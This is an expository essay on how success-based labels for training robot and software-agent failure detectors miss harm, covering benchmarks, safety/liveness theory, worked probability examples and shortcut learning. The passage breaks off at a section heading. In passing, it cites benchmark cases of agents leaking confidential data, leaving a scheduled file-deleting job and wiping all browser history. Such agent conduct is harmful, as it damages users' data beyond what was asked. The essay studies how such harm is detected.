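# When outcome-based safety labels confuse succeeding with being safe

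## Task success, harm and the labels that record them

An outcome label is a single label for a whole attempt at a task, based only on how the attempt ended, such as whether the cup reached the tray or the report reached the client. Developers of robots and software agents collect many such labels and use them to train detectors, programs that watch a later attempt as it runs and raise an alarm if it seems to be going wrong. This is a sensible way to predict whether a task will fail. It becomes doubtful when people read the alarm as a warning of danger, because an attempt can succeed and still injure someone, and many attempts fail without harming anything.

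Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup to a tray on a kitchen table while a person works beside it. Halfway there, the robot strikes the person's forearm, keeps going, and puts the cup on the tray. The scoring program checks whether the cup is on the tray before time runs out, finds that it is, and records a success.

Real scoring programs often work this way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two widely used collections of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboCasa, score vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An episode (one attempt, from the first step until recording stops) counts as a success if the objects satisfy a goal condition before a time limit. The condition can still be met if the robot slammed the bottle into the shelf, swept a salt shaker off the counter, or carried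 the cup at an angle that would have emptied it.

### Four outcomes and three labels

In the cup episode, whether the robot completed the task is separate from whether it committed a violation, meaning a breach of a stated safety constraint at any point in the episode. Together, these two facts give four possible outcomes. The right-hand columns of the table show how three common labels classify each outcome.

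| Outcome | Task completed | Violation | Task-success label | Violation label | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | yes | no | success | safe | success |
| Unsafe success | yes | yes | success | unsafe | failure |
| Harmless failure | no | no | failure | safe | failure |
| Harmful failure | no | yes | failure | unsafe | failure |

The cup episode is an unsafe success. It would have been a harmless failure if the robot had closed its gripper on empty air until time ran out, and a harmful failure if the robot had struck the forearm and then dropped the cup. A task-success label groups the actual episode with flawless deliveries, and it groups the two failures together even though only one of them caused an injury.

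A combined label counts an episode as a failure if the robot either fails the task or collides with a person. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) scores its 37 simulated tasks around moving human figures this way, so a robot that puts the object in the right place but hits someone still fails. The failure class then contains three of the four possible outcomes: failed tasks without a collision, failed tasks with one, and completed tasks with one. The best learned control model completed only 19 percent of episodes, and most failures came from clumsy handling of objects. Training data with this label would therefore contain many more handling errors than collisions. The benchmark reports the share of episodes with a collision separately, which a user who cares about collisions would need anyway.

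Violation labels ignore the task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) studies software agents that operate a computer. A program checks for a forbidden event after every action, and if it finds one, the whole episode is labelled unsafe. Under such labels, a robot that never moves gets a perfect safety record. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, therefore record for each episode whether the robot touched any object that mattered to the task, and they count episodes without such contact separately as "vacuous-safe".

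The remaining option is to record task success and harm separately. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents with two checkers. One inspects the file that the user asked for, and the other looks for signs of harm in the agent's messages, tool calls and changes to stored data. An agent that writes the requested manual but leaks confidential data in the process can pass the first check and fail the second. The safety verdict can also be inconclusive, if the run's logs are too incomplete to support an answer.

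### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists make a closely related distinction between safety and liveness. Informally, safety means that some bad thing never happens, and liveness means that some good thing eventually does. Leslie Lamport described both in 1977 while working on proofs about concurrent programs, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) added a formal definition of liveness to the existing one for safety.

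The formal version treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops simply repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of executions that have it. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, whenever σ lacks P, there is some i such that σᵢβ lacks P for every β.
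- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ has P.

A breach of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo it. "The robot never strikes a person" is a safety property. A liveness property can still be satisfied later, whatever has happened so far. "The cup eventually stands on the tray" is a liveness property, because after any number of fumbles the cup could still conceivably get there. Alpern and Schneider's examples of liveness include termination, the property that a program eventually finishes.

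They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Safe success, for example, requires that the cup arrive and that nobody get hurt before it does. A label that tests only for arrival leaves out the safety property.

Time limits complicate the match between task success and liveness properties. If a benchmark stops at step 500, the requirement to succeed "eventually" becomes a requirement to succeed "within 500 steps". This is formally a safety property, because an episode still unfinished at the limit can no longer meet the requirement. Task failure and harm still differ in when they occur. An episode that will eventually fail has not yet failed at step 200, unless an accident has made the goal physically unreachable. But striking a forearm at step 200 is a violation at that step, whatever happens later.

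This is why violations are well suited to step labels, which describe what happened at one step. Peng and colleagues translate each safety rule into a small automaton that reads the simulator's state at every step and enters a permanent "rejected" state as soon as the rule is broken. They had to avoid introducing liveness requirements by accident. For example, one of their rules forbids lifting a jar until its lid is closed. In temporal logic, the strong form of "until" also requires the lid to be closed eventually, so an idle robot would break the rule. They used the weak form, which only forbids lifting the jar before the lid is closed.

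### How a detector learns, and how researchers score it

Training starts with recorded episodes, each labeled y = 1 if the task failed and y = 0 if it succeeded. The detector must score every step, but each episode has only one label.

One solution is to copy the label to every step, as *SAFE* (2025) does. For an episode of T steps with scores s₁ to s_T, each between 0 and 1, a standard training loss is then

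−Σₜ [ y log sₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − sₜ) ].

When y is 1, every term pushes its score up, at the first step as much as at the last. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this mislabels everything the robot did properly before its mistake. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when placing it in the bowl, but copying the label to every step marks the grasp as a failure too.

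Their detector instead reads the episode up to each step t and scores the chance that it will end in failure. Training pushes the highest score in a failed episode above the highest score in a successful one by some margin. A second term in the training objective pushes the average score within a failed episode to be higher after the sharpest jump than before it. This training doesn't require anyone to mark where the mistake occurred.

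Neither method can learn about the impact on the forearm. The cup episode has y = 0, so copying the label trains the detector to treat the moment of impact as fine. The prefix method treats the impact as, at best, a misleading peak in a successful episode, and training pushes that peak down.

Both detectors set their alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples held back from training, in this case successful episodes. At each step the threshold sits some distance above the average score that successful episodes had at that step. If new episodes resemble the held-back ones, at most a chosen share of successful episodes, say 10 percent, will set off an alarm at any point. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the clutter, new objects and reworded instructions that break this condition. Any alarm in a successful episode counts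 as a false alarm, including one at the moment the robot hits the forearm.

Researchers mostly report two measures. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases caught and the share of negative cases passed, where 0.5 is also guessing. Five invented episodes and the highest score each reached are enough to calculate both.

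| Episode | Task | Violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | no | 0.9 |
| B | failed | no | 0.6 |
| C | completed | yes | 0.5 |
| D | failed | no | 0.3 |
| E | completed | no | 0.2 |

If task failure is the positive case, there are three positives (A, B, D) and two negatives (C, E), which makes six pairs. The failed episode has the higher score in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With the alarm threshold at 0.4, the detector catches two of the three failures and passes one of the two successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Raising the threshold to 0.55 lets C through and increases balanced accuracy to 0.83, but the AUROC stays the same because it does not depend on the threshold.

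When the same five scores are evaluated against violations, C is the only positive case. It scores above D and E but below A and B, so the AUROC is 2/4, the same as guessing. The detector ranks failures well but ranks harm no better than chance, and the usual results table would show only the 0.83 for failure. The threshold of 0.55, the better choice for detecting failure, is also the one that misses C.

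Published figures need careful reading. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. In one of their tests on a physical robot, always guessing "failure" earned an F1 of 0.73, while their full method earned 0.54. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 rewards constant alarms when failures are common. Their AUROC is also unusual. They trace the curve through only nine threshold settings, and the constant guesser gets 0.0, whereas the definition above (counting ties as half) would give it 0.5.

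### Failure detectors and hazard detectors

A failure detector is a program that scores an unfinished episode for the chance that the task will fail, while a hazard detector scores it for the chance of harm or a violation. The literature often presents failure detectors as safety tools. The full name of SAFECAST ends in "Safety Tracking", and the paper describes "flagging unsafe rollouts", although the training labels are success and failure. *SAFE* states that the purpose of a failure detector is to let robots "safely interact with their environments". The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) includes execution-failure monitoring among its safety mechanisms.

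A robot that drops a dish has failed at its task and may also have left broken china on the floor. Stopping a robot early when it has started to go wrong is often prudent. Where failure and harm tend to occur together, a failure detector will catch some of the harm. How much it catches depends on how often harm occurs without failure, which a success rate doesn't measure.

Safety engineers have long argued against treating success as safety. In a column in Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in dangerous systems for nearly 40 years, lists equating reliability with safety as a common misconception. Her example is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while polluting its surroundings. Most such systems have both a mission and constraints on how they may pursue it, and she writes that failing at the mission is "not equivalent to a hazard or an accident".

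*SafeLoop* (2026) presents a hazard detector for robot arms. The paper defines a hazard as an event that risks damage or loss of control, such as dropping an object or knocking over a bystander object, and explicitly excludes ordinary failures like a missed grasp. The detector predicts whether a hazard will occur within a fixed number of steps and how soon, and its labels don't depend on how the episode ends.

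### Why outcome labels are so common

Hazard labels may be closer to what people want to know, but other labels are used mostly because they cost less. A few lines of simulator code can test whether a cup is on a tray, and the same test works for the next hundred thousand episodes. Two laboratories that run it on the same episode will get the same answer. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods for judging robot behaviour, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe outcome-derived targets as inexpensive labels that need little further annotation. Human annotations are sparser but capture qualities that outcome labels omit. The survey also points out that a model can learn the difference between finished and failed endings from outcome labels, but has to learn any other distinction from another source.

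Judging when danger began takes much longer. *DreamGuard* (2026) needed to identify the first hazardous step in recorded episodes of software agents, defined as the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard if the agent carried it out. Merely suspicious actions did not count. Where the original data lacked reliable step labels, a language model proposed one, two people reviewed it independently, and someone then settled any disagreements. The first hazardous step remained unclear in some episodes, which *DreamGuard* excluded from its timing measurements.

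Simulation removes much of this labour. Peng and colleagues ran their automata over 8,000 demonstrations, about 11.6 million frames, without asking anyone to watch them. Somebody still had to write the rules, which involves choices that are not needed for a goal condition. Fan and colleagues set ceilings of 200 newtons for contact force, 15 degrees for the tilt of a carried object and 5 millimetres for the movement of a bystander object. They had to switch off the tilt rule for sliding a bottle into a wine rack, because the bottle cannot stay upright. A physical robot has no simulator state to read, and *SafeLoop* relied on clips that people had annotated by hand for its real-robot footage.

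## Theory: why a detector trained on results comes to measure progress

Suppose a developer uses outcome-based labels, records a very large number of episodes, and trains a failure detector flexible enough to fit any pattern in them. After training, each score equals the chance that the task will fail, given the episode so far. That chance is usually small when the task is nearly done.

### What training converges to

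Let x stand for everything the detector has received from an unfinished episode, such as the images, the actions and the number of steps. As before, the label Y is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Now collect all the training episodes that begin with x, and let p be the share of them that fail. The detector must give them all the same score s, because at this point they look identical. Averaged over these episodes, the cross-entropy loss from the previous section is

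L(s) = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s).

If p = P(Y = 1 | x), the expected cross-entropy of a score s has slope −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p. With enough data, the best score is therefore P(Y = 1 | x). *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) relies on the general form of this result, that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. This means that the true probability minimises it on average, provided the model can represent that probability.

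In the theory of sequential decisions, the chance of eventual success from the current state is called the value function. An example from Emadi (2026), *The Critical Horizon*, shows how strongly it depends on the work remaining. If a process has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each is right 99 percent of the time, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An ideal failure detector's score is one minus this chance, so it would start at 0.63. After 90 correct steps, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the score is down to 0.10. The score falls because fewer steps remain, even though the chance of an error at each step is still 1 percent.

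The score doesn't fall in every episode. If finished episodes count as 0 for success and 1 for failure, the average score over all episodes stays at the overall failure rate throughout, so a rise in the other episodes must offset any fall in those heading for success. And if the hardest part comes last, like pushing a plug into a socket, the score can stay high until the final few steps.

Danger affects the best score only if it changes the chance of finishing. Suppose the arm is in the same position at two moments in the cup task, but at one of them a person's forearm is in the way. If the robot shoves the forearm aside and delivers the cup just as often, both moments have the same p and the same score. If shoving past people helps the robot beat the time limit, the score is lower for the dangerous behaviour. But if collisions often knock the cup over, the score is higher when the forearm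 is there, and the failure detector picks up some of the danger.

Fan and colleagues found the same problem when they trained robots on pairs of successful episodes. A signal based on success could not rank one episode in a pair above the other, but safety labels could. Only the safety labels improved the safety of a policy (the rule a robot uses to choose actions) that already succeeded nearly every time.

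Other losses need their own calculation. One version of *SAFE* uses cross-entropy, but another adds a positive amount to its score at every step, so the score can never fall. Its loss is linear, which pushes the amount added at each step towards zero where successful episodes dominate and towards the maximum where failed ones do. Progress therefore makes the score climb more slowly. The alarm threshold also changes with time, so an alarm depends on whether the score climbs faster than it usually does in successful episodes.

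The stated aim of *SAFE* is to predict task failure, and nearness to completion is legitimate evidence for that. It becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being what the label was meant to measure, only when someone reads the score as a measure of danger. The chance of finishing also depends on more than elapsed time. In one episode that *SAFE* illustrates, the robot drops a pot halfway through, and the network's internal features then move into a region typical of failing episodes. A good failure score should rise sharply at that point, however many steps have passed.

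### Adding violations to the label

The obvious fix is the combined label, which *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that operate a computer, uses to score runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history that should stay. An agent that deletes all the browser's history fails, even though it did what the user asked.

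Write F for task failure and V for a violation. The best score for the combined label is

P(F or V | x) = P(F | x) + P(V and not F | x).

The first term is the old failure score, and it can easily outweigh the second. Suppose that early in an episode the chance of failure is 40 percent and the chance of an unsafe success is 3 percent, while near the end they are 5 and 12 percent. The chance of an unsafe success has quadrupled, but the combined score has dropped from 43 to 17 percent.

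A pure violation label, like the one in *Beyond Task Completion*, removes the failure term. Its best score is the chance that the episode will contain a violation by the time it ends. If x already shows a violation, the score is 1 from then on, even if the robot is now parked safely in a corner. Otherwise it depends on all the steps still to come. Let hₖ be the chance of a violation at step k, given that none has happened before. After t steps of an episode with T steps, the score is

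1 − (1 − hₜ₊₁)(1 − hₜ₊₂) … (1 − h_T).

This can be large because the next step is dangerous, or because there are many fairly safe steps left.

### A hundred steps with the danger at the end

An example is an episode with 100 steps remaining, in which the chance of harm is 0.001 at each of the first 90 steps and 0.02 at each of the last ten, perhaps because the robot works near a person only in those last steps. The table gives the chance of harm over three periods, assuming no harm has happened yet.

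| Steps left | Before the end | Within the next ten steps | At the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 19.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The probability of a violation is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 25 percent, at the start and about 18 percent with ten steps left. A detector trained on the whole-episode violation label would therefore rate the start as more dangerous. A detector trained to predict harm within ten steps would rate the later moment as about 18 times more dangerous. Both would be perfectly calibrated for what they were trained to predict.

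The whole-episode figure correctly reflects that fewer remaining steps mean less remaining exposure. Someone deciding whether to start the robot, or whether to leave it unattended until it finishes, should want the 25 percent. But the person at the table needs to know when to pull their arm back, and a score that declines as the robot approaches doesn't help them decide that. The ten-step label has a small version of the same problem, since its score falls from 18 to 2 percent over the final steps while the danger at each step stays the same.

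Medical statisticians also separate these quantities, distinguishing an event's hazard, the rate at which it occurs among those still at risk, from the probability that it ever happens. Each determines the other when only one event is possible. *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* explains that this one-to-one relationship is lost when several events compete to happen first, because the probability of one event then depends on the hazards of all of them. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk*, a study of first diseases in men with HIV, points out that a higher hazard for the competing events therefore lowers the probability of the event of interest.

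If an episode ends when the task is done, a robot that finishes sooner has less time to cause harm. Suppose harm has a 0.2 percent chance at every step. If the robot also has a 1 percent chance of finishing at every step, the chance that harm comes first is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent. If the robot is closer to completion and has a 4 percent chance of finishing at every step, the chance of harm coming first is 0.2/4.2, or about 5 percent. The risk over the whole episode is more than two thirds lower, even though no single step is safer. The rule for ending a recording therefore affects even a label that ignores task success.

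### What the label leaves out

In the 100-step example, the label records every harm, but real labels omit some of the evidence, such as near misses. If a robot's elbow passes a centimetre from someone's face, the episode counts as safe, just as it would if the room were empty.

Low and colleagues test their method on simulated robots whose costs add up over an episode, with a total of up to 25 counting as acceptable. An episode that reaches 24 gets the same label as one that stays at zero. Training can recover part of the difference if similar episodes often go over the limit, which raises the score for their shared early steps, but this requires enough episodes that go over. If one close pass in a thousand ends in contact, a thousand recordings of close passes will contain about one positive example, while labels based on distance would have flagged all thousand.

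Harm after the recording stops is a worse problem, because collecting more episodes doesn't help. A cup left half over the edge of the tray may fall a minute later. A software agent can finish its report and leave behind a scheduled job that deletes files overnight. If recording stops at success, no training episode contains these events, so the detector learns only the chance that harm occurs before the recording ends.

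Hospital records have a similar gap after patients go home. *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness* analyses 478 patients admitted to a hospital in Barcelona. The researchers did not know whether patients survived after follow-up ended. The study treats discharge home as a competing event, which gives a proper estimate of the risk of dying in hospital, but no statistical adjustment can show how many of the discharged patients died at home.

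### Which step was to blame

Given enough labelled episodes, a detector might learn which steps caused the harm and flag only those, instead of just forecasting the outcome. Identifying those steps is the credit assignment problem, and a single label per episode is often consistent with several answers.

The simplest approach is to copy the label to every step. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator marks a stretch of behaviour as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. For each state and action, the estimated chance of being safe then converges to the share of its appearances that fall in stretches marked safe. Suppose 100 episodes pass through a doorway and 60 of them later hit a crate on the other side. The doorway's estimated chance of being safe is 0.4, and the method classifies it as unsafe because this is below one half.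 The estimate is a reasonable forecast of trouble, but the doorway itself is safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that such errors are guaranteed to disappear only when each stretch is one step long, which means labelling each step separately.

They also prove that the learned cost errs only by treating safe states as unsafe, because a truly unsafe state can never appear in a stretch marked safe. If every relevant state appears in the feedback, a robot that stays within its limit on the learned cost will also stay within the true limit. This guarantee requires labels that mark violations. If the labels mark task failure instead, the moment when the robot hits the forearm appears in many successful episodes, and the learned cost can err in either direction.

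*TraCeS* writes the predicted chance that an episode contains no violation as a product of factors between 0 and 1, one for each step, rather than assigning the full label to every step. A factor well below 1 marks a step that made a violation much more likely. If an episode has three steps and the predicted chance is 0.2, the factors could be 0.2, 1 and 1, attributing the risk to the first step, or 1, 1 and 0.2, attributing it to the last, or about 0.585 each. All three fit the label equally well. Other episodes narrow the choice, because a step that also appears in many acceptable episodes tends to get a factor near 1, but they can't separate steps that always occur together.

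Low and colleagues describe a clear case of this in a simpler method they built for comparison. It learns a cost for each step and a limit on the total cost, and predicts whether an episode is acceptable from the difference between its total and the limit. Adding the same number to the limit and to every episode's total changes no prediction. For example, one could add 10 to the limit and 10 to the cost of a harmless opening move that all episodes share. The fit would be equally good, but that move might look like the most dangerous thing the robot does. Low and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity in the costs may have contributed to the method's erratic results. On a simulated hopping robot, the method ended with an average cost of 284 against a limit of 25, while *TraCeS* averaged 17.

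The *TraCeS* scores tend to peak near the step at which the true total crosses the limit. This is good evidence that coarse labels can locate violations, although the labels in these experiments were more frequent than once per episode. They came every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every 5 in the shorter ones, which already narrows down where the violation happened. Low and colleagues call the learned scores surrogates useful for control and say that they should not be read as the recovered true costs.

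### How much the missing step labels cost

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical defence of outcome labels. It assumes that every step has a reward and that the recorded outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals. The paper proves that when these step rewards are used to estimate a new policy's average total, the error grows only polynomially with the length of the episode. The recorded episodes have to cover the states and actions that the new policy will visit, but covering its complete sequences of actions, a far harder requirement, is unnecessary.

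A violation label fits this framework if the first violation has the value 1, everything else has the value 0, and the state records whether a violation has already happened. The total then equals the label. With a task-success label, a collision that doesn't affect the task adds nothing to the total, so no method can recover it from the total.

The guarantee also concerns totals. If every episode passes once through both of two states, A and B, or through neither, then shifting a penalty from B to A leaves every total unchanged. The guarantee still holds, but the alarm goes off in the wrong place. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the ambiguity that Low and colleagues describe. That ambiguity is less of a problem for choosing between two policies than for relying on an alarm.

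Jia and colleagues also show that rewarding each step with the expected outcome after the action, as some developers do, can lead to bad policies. The advantage, which is that expected outcome minus the average expected from the same state, works for any policy. This is relevant to failure scores because, roughly, the level of a score reflects how much of the task remains, while a sudden change in it points to an action that helped or hurt. A detector that looked for sudden changes would depend less on progress, but it would still miss a collision that leaves the chance of finishing unchanged.

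Other theoretical results are less favourable to outcome labels. *The Critical Horizon* asks how many episodes it takes to tell whether step t was sound or faulty when only the final result is available. Let Δ² measure how different the possible states are immediately after a sound step and a faulty one, and suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference. In an episode of H steps, keeping the total error rate of the test below ε takes at least

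n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²)

episodes, as long as the signal that survives to the end is weak. The requirement grows exponentially with the distance to the end. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million episodes, a learner can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the outcome. With η = 0.7, the limit is 32. A collision that leaves everything relevant to the task unchanged has Δ² = 0, and then no number of episodes is enough.

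*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also shows an exponential gap between feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps, for a learner that collects its own data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a smaller gap for chains of reasoning, where step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. Neither result contradicts Jia and colleagues, whose assumptions are different. Emadi places his setting outside theirs because coverage in his gets exponentially worse as episodes get longer. Which theory fits a particular robot depends on how well the recordings cover what it may do next, which a developer would have to measure.

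### Hindsight labels and noise

Outcome labels can also be defended if the detector's aim is to estimate the chance of eventual failure. Park and colleagues complained that copying a failure label to every step mislabels the steps that the robot performed properly. Under this aim, though, a good grasp followed by a dropped carrot is one sample of the chance of failure after such a grasp. Other episodes with the same grasp end well, and averaging over all of them gives the right estimate. On this view, hindsight makes the labels noisy but not biased.

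Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, proves a precise version of this for faults in a simulated chemical plant. A group of sensor readings freezes, and the operator doesn't know whether a network link has failed or an input module has frozen. Tracing the link takes two minutes, while the wrong repair wastes most of an hour as the plant drifts towards a shutdown. A hindsight label for an action is its loss under the actual cause. A belief label is the average of its losses under both causes, weighted by how likely each was given what the operator knew.

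The proposition needs two assumptions. The probabilities assigned to the two causes must be correct, and the joint distribution of the two cost estimates, given what the operator knew, must not depend on which cause is the true one. Hindsight and belief labels then have the same mean, so a model trained with squared error converges to the same predictions on either. Belief labels have a lower variance, by at least

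π₁π₂(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the causes and μ₁ and μ₂ the expected costs under them. If the causes are equally likely and an action costs 100 under one and nothing under the other, hindsight labels jump between 0 and 100 while the belief label stays at 50. The variance removed is 2,500, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 50.

This is a good answer to the charge that hindsight labels are wrong, but their noise can lead to worse decisions. On a test set with many high-stakes decisions, a decision rule trained on belief labels had 11 percent less regret (how much worse its choices were than the best available action) than the same rule trained on hindsight labels. For ambiguous decisions with no backup channel for the readings, the reduction was 27 percent. On a more ordinary mix of incidents, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The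 noise is larger relative to the risk when harm is rare. If harm follows from a state 1 percent of the time, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, as large as the risk itself.

Hindsight labels are also a poor guide to which action was best at the time. In the ambiguous decisions without a backup channel, gathering evidence first was the best choice 33 percent of the time according to belief labels, but only 2 percent according to hindsight labels, which are assigned as if the true cause were already known and so leave nothing to investigate. Mohammadi Ruzbahani notes that hindsight labels can still give a fair comparison of the average losses of two complete decision rules.

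The proposition compares two labels for the same quantity, here a cost that already includes plant shutdowns. It gives no reason to think that labels for task failure will average out to the chance of injury.

### When outcome labels suffice

An outcome label is enough for predicting task failure if there are enough recorded episodes and they resemble future ones. The same label can also rank situations by danger if failure and harm rise and fall together across the situations that matter. A robot carrying acid might be such a case, since almost any dropped load is both a failure and a harm. A developer would have to check this link against an independent record of harm.

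When a task can fail without harm or succeed despite it, the label has to record violations, and recording has to continue long enough for delayed harm to appear. A whole-episode label also fits only if the user wants to estimate the risk over the rest of the episode. For a stop button, the relevant period is roughly the time it takes to notice the alarm and stop the robot. A whole-episode violation label can still rank situations correctly for this purpose if they have the same number of steps left and similar danger later on, because the later danger then adds about the same amount to each situation's estimated risk.

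Finding the step that caused the harm can require more than a label on the final result. Emadi gives a manufacturing example with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. If each stage preserves at most 90 percent of the signal, the limit is 72 stages, so testing the finished wafer is enough. At 85 percent, the limit drops to 47 and at least one intermediate inspection is necessary. For a robot, this could mean checking for violations periodically instead of labelling every step.

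### A test that crosses progress with danger

We can test the theory by varying the distance to completion and the presence of a hazard separately. We can stop the cup episode with either 100 or 10 steps to go, and in each case either leave the path clear or put a forearm in the way of the next ten steps. This gives four situations to show the detector.

To get definite predictions, suppose each remaining step of the task has a 99 percent chance of succeeding, and the task succeeds only if they all do. The chance of harm is 2 percent per step while the forearm is in the way and 0.1 percent otherwise. Suppose also that harm neither stops the robot nor changes its chance of finishing. These assumptions give the following ideal scores under four labels.

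| Situation | Task failed | Task failed or violation | Violation by the end | Violation within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps left, clear path | 63% | 67% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 steps left, forearm in the way | 63% | 73% | 25% | 18% |
| 10 steps left, clear path | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 steps left, forearm in the way | 10% | 26% | 18% | 18% |

The failure detector's score should depend on distance and not on the forearm. A detector trained on the combined label should give scores that depend partly on the forearm, but it should still score the clear path with 100 steps left far higher than the forearm with 10 steps left. With the whole-episode violation label, the score should depend on both distance and danger. Only the ten-step label should give scores that depend on the forearm alone.

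*V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, shows how to build the comparison between hazard and no hazard. Each risky task has a twin with the same relevant workflow under benign conditions. In one risky task, a check that always fails blocks a code merge, while in its twin the checks pass. If an agent can't complete the twin, the benchmark leaves the risky task out of its main safety measure, so that the agent doesn't look safe merely because it couldn't do the work. A crossed test would add the second comparison by starting each task in the pair from both an early and a late point.

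The experimenter would also have to let the robot continue many times from each of the four situations and count how often it finishes. If the forearm makes the robot fail more often, even an ideal failure detector should give a higher score when the forearm is there, so the higher score would not show whether it detects danger itself. The test is informative when the forearm leaves the completion rate unchanged. If a failure detector still gave clearly higher scores with the forearm there, it would be picking up something about danger that its label, on this theory, did not train it to detect.

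## Experiments on shortcuts and causal confusion in trained models

Researchers have run tests like this one on other models, separating two features that went together in the training data and checking which one the model learned to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the subject its usual name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests, whose examples come from the same source as the training data, but fail under harder conditions.

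Their simplest demonstration is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout. When position no longer predicts shape, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned the position. At least three rules fit the training images: the shape, the position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing on images with the original layout cannot show which rule the network learned. The type of network also matters, because a convolutional network, a common design for images, could not have learned this shortcut.

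Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

An older pneumonia project comes closer to the problem with outcome labels. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A rule-learning program trained on the records produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in their 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It covered 14,199 patients, 10.86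 percent of whom died. Their new model, which graphs the effect of each input, showed the same pattern.

The labels were accurate and the pattern was real. Asthma patients with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Their lower death rate did not mean that they were in less danger and could go home. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 percent of asthma patients would die at home but only 5 percent die in intensive care, while 11 percent of other patients die under ordinary hospital care. A perfectly trained model would give the asthma patients a predicted risk of 5 percent. If the hospital sent patients with low predicted risk home, the asthma patients would lose the treatment that made their risk low, and 30 percent of them would die. Collecting more records under the same admission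 policy would only make the 5 percent estimate more precise.

Measuring accuracy didn't reveal the asthma problem. On one dataset, the project's neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients because, although they knew how to correct the asthma problem in the networks, they couldn't inspect them for others like it. Similar problems may well have existed, since chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk in the 2015 model. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

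Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think the usual account of this case misidentifies the problem. In their view, the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive without it. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients. Lasko and colleagues therefore object to the 2015 repair, removing or redrawing the asthma graph by hand, because it fixes only one input and leaves the mismatch between what the model estimates and what its users want to know.

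The same mismatch could easily arise with robots. If a supervisor takes over whenever someone gets close to the robot's arm, recorded episodes with a person nearby may contain less harm than the rest. A detector trained on all these episodes could learn that a nearby person lowers the risk, which would be true only while the supervisor was there.

Lasko and colleagues also describe a common timing problem in medical data. Training records for patients who develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may end when sepsis begins, while other patients' records cover the whole stay. A model can then infer the label partly from the time since admission. Robot recordings that stop at success have a similar weakness, which elapsed-time baselines are meant to expose.

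### Causal confusion in imitation learning

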